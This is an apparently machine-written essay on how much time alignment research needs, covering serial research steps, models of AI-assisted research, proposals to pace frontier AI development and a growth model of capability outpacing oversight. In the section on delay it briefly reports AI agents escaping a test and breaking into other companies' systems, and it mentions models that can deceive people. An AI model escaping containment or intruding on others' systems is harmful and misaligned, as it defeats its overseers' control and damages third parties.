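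If each research agenda consists of steps that must be done in order, funders have more reason to back several agendas at the same time. A small team can work through the steps of each one, whereas a funder who tries the agendas one after another may run out of time before reaching the right one. Adding people to a favourite agenda would not make up for starting the others late.

### Training people or buying results

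Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project addresses this choice. It describes five ways the timing of work affects its value.

Ord uses *nearsightedness* to mean the difficulty of seeing distant dangers clearly, which is a reason to wait. People who start early may choose the wrong problem, or they may do work that ordinary AI researchers would have done anyway.

The other four effects favour acting early. *Course setting* means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction, and correcting a mistake is worth more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* means a lasting gain in skill, influence or efficiency that takes little effort to maintain. This is why people get degrees at the start of their careers. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Ordinary investments might pay for twice as much work after two or three decades, while recruiting can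 grow a movement by more than 10% a year until it has reached most of the people likely to join. *Serial depth* is Ord's term for a long chain of steps that must be done one after another.

Ord concluded that people should put more of their early effort into general resources such as money, influence and skilled workers, which remain useful even if the danger differs from what they expected. Most direct research could come later, as long as it left time for the steps that must be done in sequence. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was real, win academic respect for the subject or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

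He was planning for 25 to 35 years. With two years left, an investment that earns 3% a year pays for only 6% more work. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait, because researchers can already study AI systems that attack real computers. Both changes favour direct research, though training can still be worthwhile within a few years, depending on how quickly newcomers become useful.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 50 of them spend a year training 100 newcomers, who then work as well as anyone else. Measured from the start of training, the field's total research catches up with what it would have been without the training after 1.5 years if λ is 1, 1.7 years if λ is 0.5, and 1.8 years if λ is 0.25. After five years, the field is ahead by 70%, 27% and 12% respectively. More crowding (a lower λ) therefore delays catching up only slightly, but greatly reduces the gain. If the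 newcomers take three years to train, the field can't catch up before a three-year deadline, whatever λ is.

### Does early human work add to AI's work or multiply it?

If AI systems are going to do most alignment research, human research today may matter very little. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, uses two simple models to explain disagreement about this. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain total amount of research, whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' work, so output depends on human understanding multiplied by AI effort.

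Suppose people will contribute 100 units of research and AI systems will contribute 10,000. In the additive model, 10% more human research raises the total by about 0.1%. In the multiplicative model, a 10% improvement in human understanding raises output by 10%, however large the AI workforce becomes.

One reader of the post doubted that expert human supervisors would be the bottleneck for long, and preferred to work on methods of overseeing AI. Better oversight, in this reader's view, would let companies use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe, which would help every area of research. Another participant objected that nobody can measure that risk, and that doing so would take the kind of basic scientific progress the first reader wanted to postpone. The reply was that experts disagree much less about the risk from a particular, well-tested model in a particular use than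 about the risk from AI in general.

Both models could be right about different work. In Anthropic's August study, agents that started without a human idea did at least as well on jailbreaks as agents that started with one, so human expertise in the subject multiplied the agents' output very little. But people had designed the tests the agents used to check whether they had succeeded. Conceptual research has no such tests, and an AI's output there may be useful only to the extent that someone can judge it. A reader of the post reported getting useful answers from language models only on questions they could almost answer already.

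A reasonable way to set priorities, from the same discussion, is to work now on whatever lets people safely use AI systems as researchers, on conceptual and policy questions that AI will be slow to help with, and on problems that a few years of effort could make quick for AI to solve. Some of this work is serial, because AI systems can't start on a problem until people have put it into a suitable form.

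The two models also differ on when a delay is most useful. In the additive model, a one-month delay after AI systems have made alignment research ten times faster is worth as much as a ten-month delay today. In the multiplicative model, an earlier delay might be better, because it would give people time to learn enough to direct the AI systems well.

### Proposals to slow AI down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being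 Able to Pace*, points out that the employees weren't yet asking anyone to change speed.

The letter therefore adds no research time by itself, though it would make it easier to gain time later. The preparation may itself include steps that must happen in order, because governments can't enforce a limit until they can check whether companies are obeying it.

*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, quotes one signatory who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away at the present pace. If automation made progress ten times faster, dangerous AI would arrive in six months. Limiting progress to three times today's pace would mean it arrived in 20 months instead, giving alignment researchers 14 more months.

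Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in November. He suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use a significantly more capable new frontier model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the period. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without human involvement or understanding.

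Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians and very uncertain, and those for the waiting periods assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

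| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the same forecasting model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic can continue the rest of its research during those weeks. But some alignment work, such as changing the data a model will learn from, has to happen before the model's main training begins, and the delay gives researchers six more weeks for it.

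### What the wait buys for alignment

Suppose AI research is a year from full automation, and a 60- to 90-day wait extends that to 14 months. The present alignment staff would do 17% more research before automation. To get the same increase without the wait, funders would have to pay for 17% more staff if λ is 1, 36% more if it is 0.5 and 85% more if it is 0.25.

If alignment depends on steps that must be done one after another, waiting two more months raises the chance of success only by the probability that the steps take between 12 and 14 months in total.

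The wait may help alignment research more than its length suggests, because it applies only to capabilities research. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's safety and security teams can use a new model during the company's 14-day wait, so alignment researchers would still get new models to study, which a complete halt would prevent. If a new model makes its users' research twice as fast, an alignment team could do 150 days' work during a 75-day wait while the capabilities teams did 75. Companies would have to separate the two kinds of work honestly, which is difficult when a method such as training from human feedback makes a model both better behaved and more useful.

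Lifland's figures also suggest that roughly half of the longer delay would come after AI research was fully automated. If AI systems were doing good alignment research by then, two extra months could be far more useful than two months today. But if people couldn't yet tell whether that research was good, they might spend most of the extra time reviewing it.

Amodei's argument for slowing down now also depends on what researchers can study. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models offer far more to learn from, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This claim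 about recovery fits experiments on agents and written reasoning better than it fits theory, which researchers could have worked on in 2023.

A delay can also help even if alignment researchers make no use of it, for example by giving people time to fix vulnerable software. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

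### Objections from both sides

Many critics doubt that a slowdown would happen at all. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of one because Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk supported Amodei's call in September, according to Parekh, as did Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

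If one company waits and its rivals don't, the deadline hardly moves, since it depends on whoever builds dangerous AI first. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he wants a law. He also says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A purely American slowdown could therefore use up that lead while delaying the deadline by no more than about a year.

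David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the companies want rules that protect them from competition. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports his view from September, and *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had already answered a similar charge in Fortune (2026), saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting them. If Sacks is right, gaining the extra time would seriously harm the public by weakening competition, but the time would allow just as much alignment research.

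Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying such cures by a year would lead to many deaths, so people who think alignment is nearly solved have good reason to oppose delay.

Lifland objects that the proposal is much too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his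 claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

The two sides seem to disagree about how long the remaining work will take, as well as about politics. A year or two is a lot of time if alignment mostly needs more experiments on today's models, but very little if it needs several rounds of new concepts. Amodei's position is reasonable if few of the remaining steps have to happen one after another, but neither he nor Lifland has measured how many do.

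### Moving researchers out of capabilities

A company can gain both alignment staff and time by moving people from capabilities research to alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. The people who move may do weaker work at first, as most scientists do after changing subject, but capabilities research loses them immediately.

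In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out what would happen if a company did the same with AI researchers. They assume that AI systems do all the research, so the workforce grows in proportion to the capability of AI, A. If a share s of that workforce stays in capabilities research, then:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · (s · k · A)^λ

Here c and k are constants. If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds more to the workforce than to the difficulty of the next improvement, and A becomes infinite in finite time, as in Trammell's model when the cap doesn't matter.

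Moving a constant share of the AI workforce to other work delays the runaway but doesn't prevent it, because the growing workforce eventually outweighs any fixed reduction. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, moving half of the workforce makes the runaway take 2.6 times as long. In Li and colleagues' illustration, that is about 44 months instead of 17, a delay of more than two years that would be very valuable to alignment researchers.

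To prevent the runaway, the company has to move a larger share of its workforce to other work as AI improves. Li and colleagues model the share that stays as A^(−γ), where A is AI capability relative to its starting level. The runaway disappears if γ is at least 1 − β/λ, or 0.28 with these estimates. At that threshold, 47% of the workforce would be doing other work when AI was ten times as capable, and 85% when it was a thousand times as capable. Capability would then grow exponentially, or more slowly if the share moved to other work rose faster.

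The result depends on the strong assumptions that the exponents never change, computing power and data never run short, nothing the transferred AI systems discover helps capabilities, and no competitor keeps its whole workforce on capabilities. The estimate for λ is also above 1, the opposite of crowding. If capabilities research is as crowded as most of the patent studies suggest, with λ below 0.85, and β is still 1.01, there is no runaway. Li and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

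They also studied a fixed delay between improving AI and using it for research, much like Amodei's waiting period. In that model, any fixed delay prevents A from becoming infinite, but growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and the same exponents, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI 10 times as capable as at the start would then be 100 times as capable after one such period and 10,000 times as capable after the next.

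Preventing a runaway doesn't ensure that oversight keeps up with capability. In one example, Li and colleagues gradually move almost the whole workforce to oversight, and capability grows exponentially. But oversight research is harder (λ = 1, β = 2), so a hundredfold rise in capability eventually comes with only about a tenfold rise in oversight.

If the share is constant, whether oversight keeps falling further behind depends on λ minus β in each field. The central estimates for capabilities research give 0.39. If alignment research had a λ of 0.5, its β could be at most 0.11 for oversight to keep pace. Moving more researchers into alignment would not change the long-run result unless λ minus β were exactly equal in the two fields, though it could still get a safety method finished before the model it is needed for.
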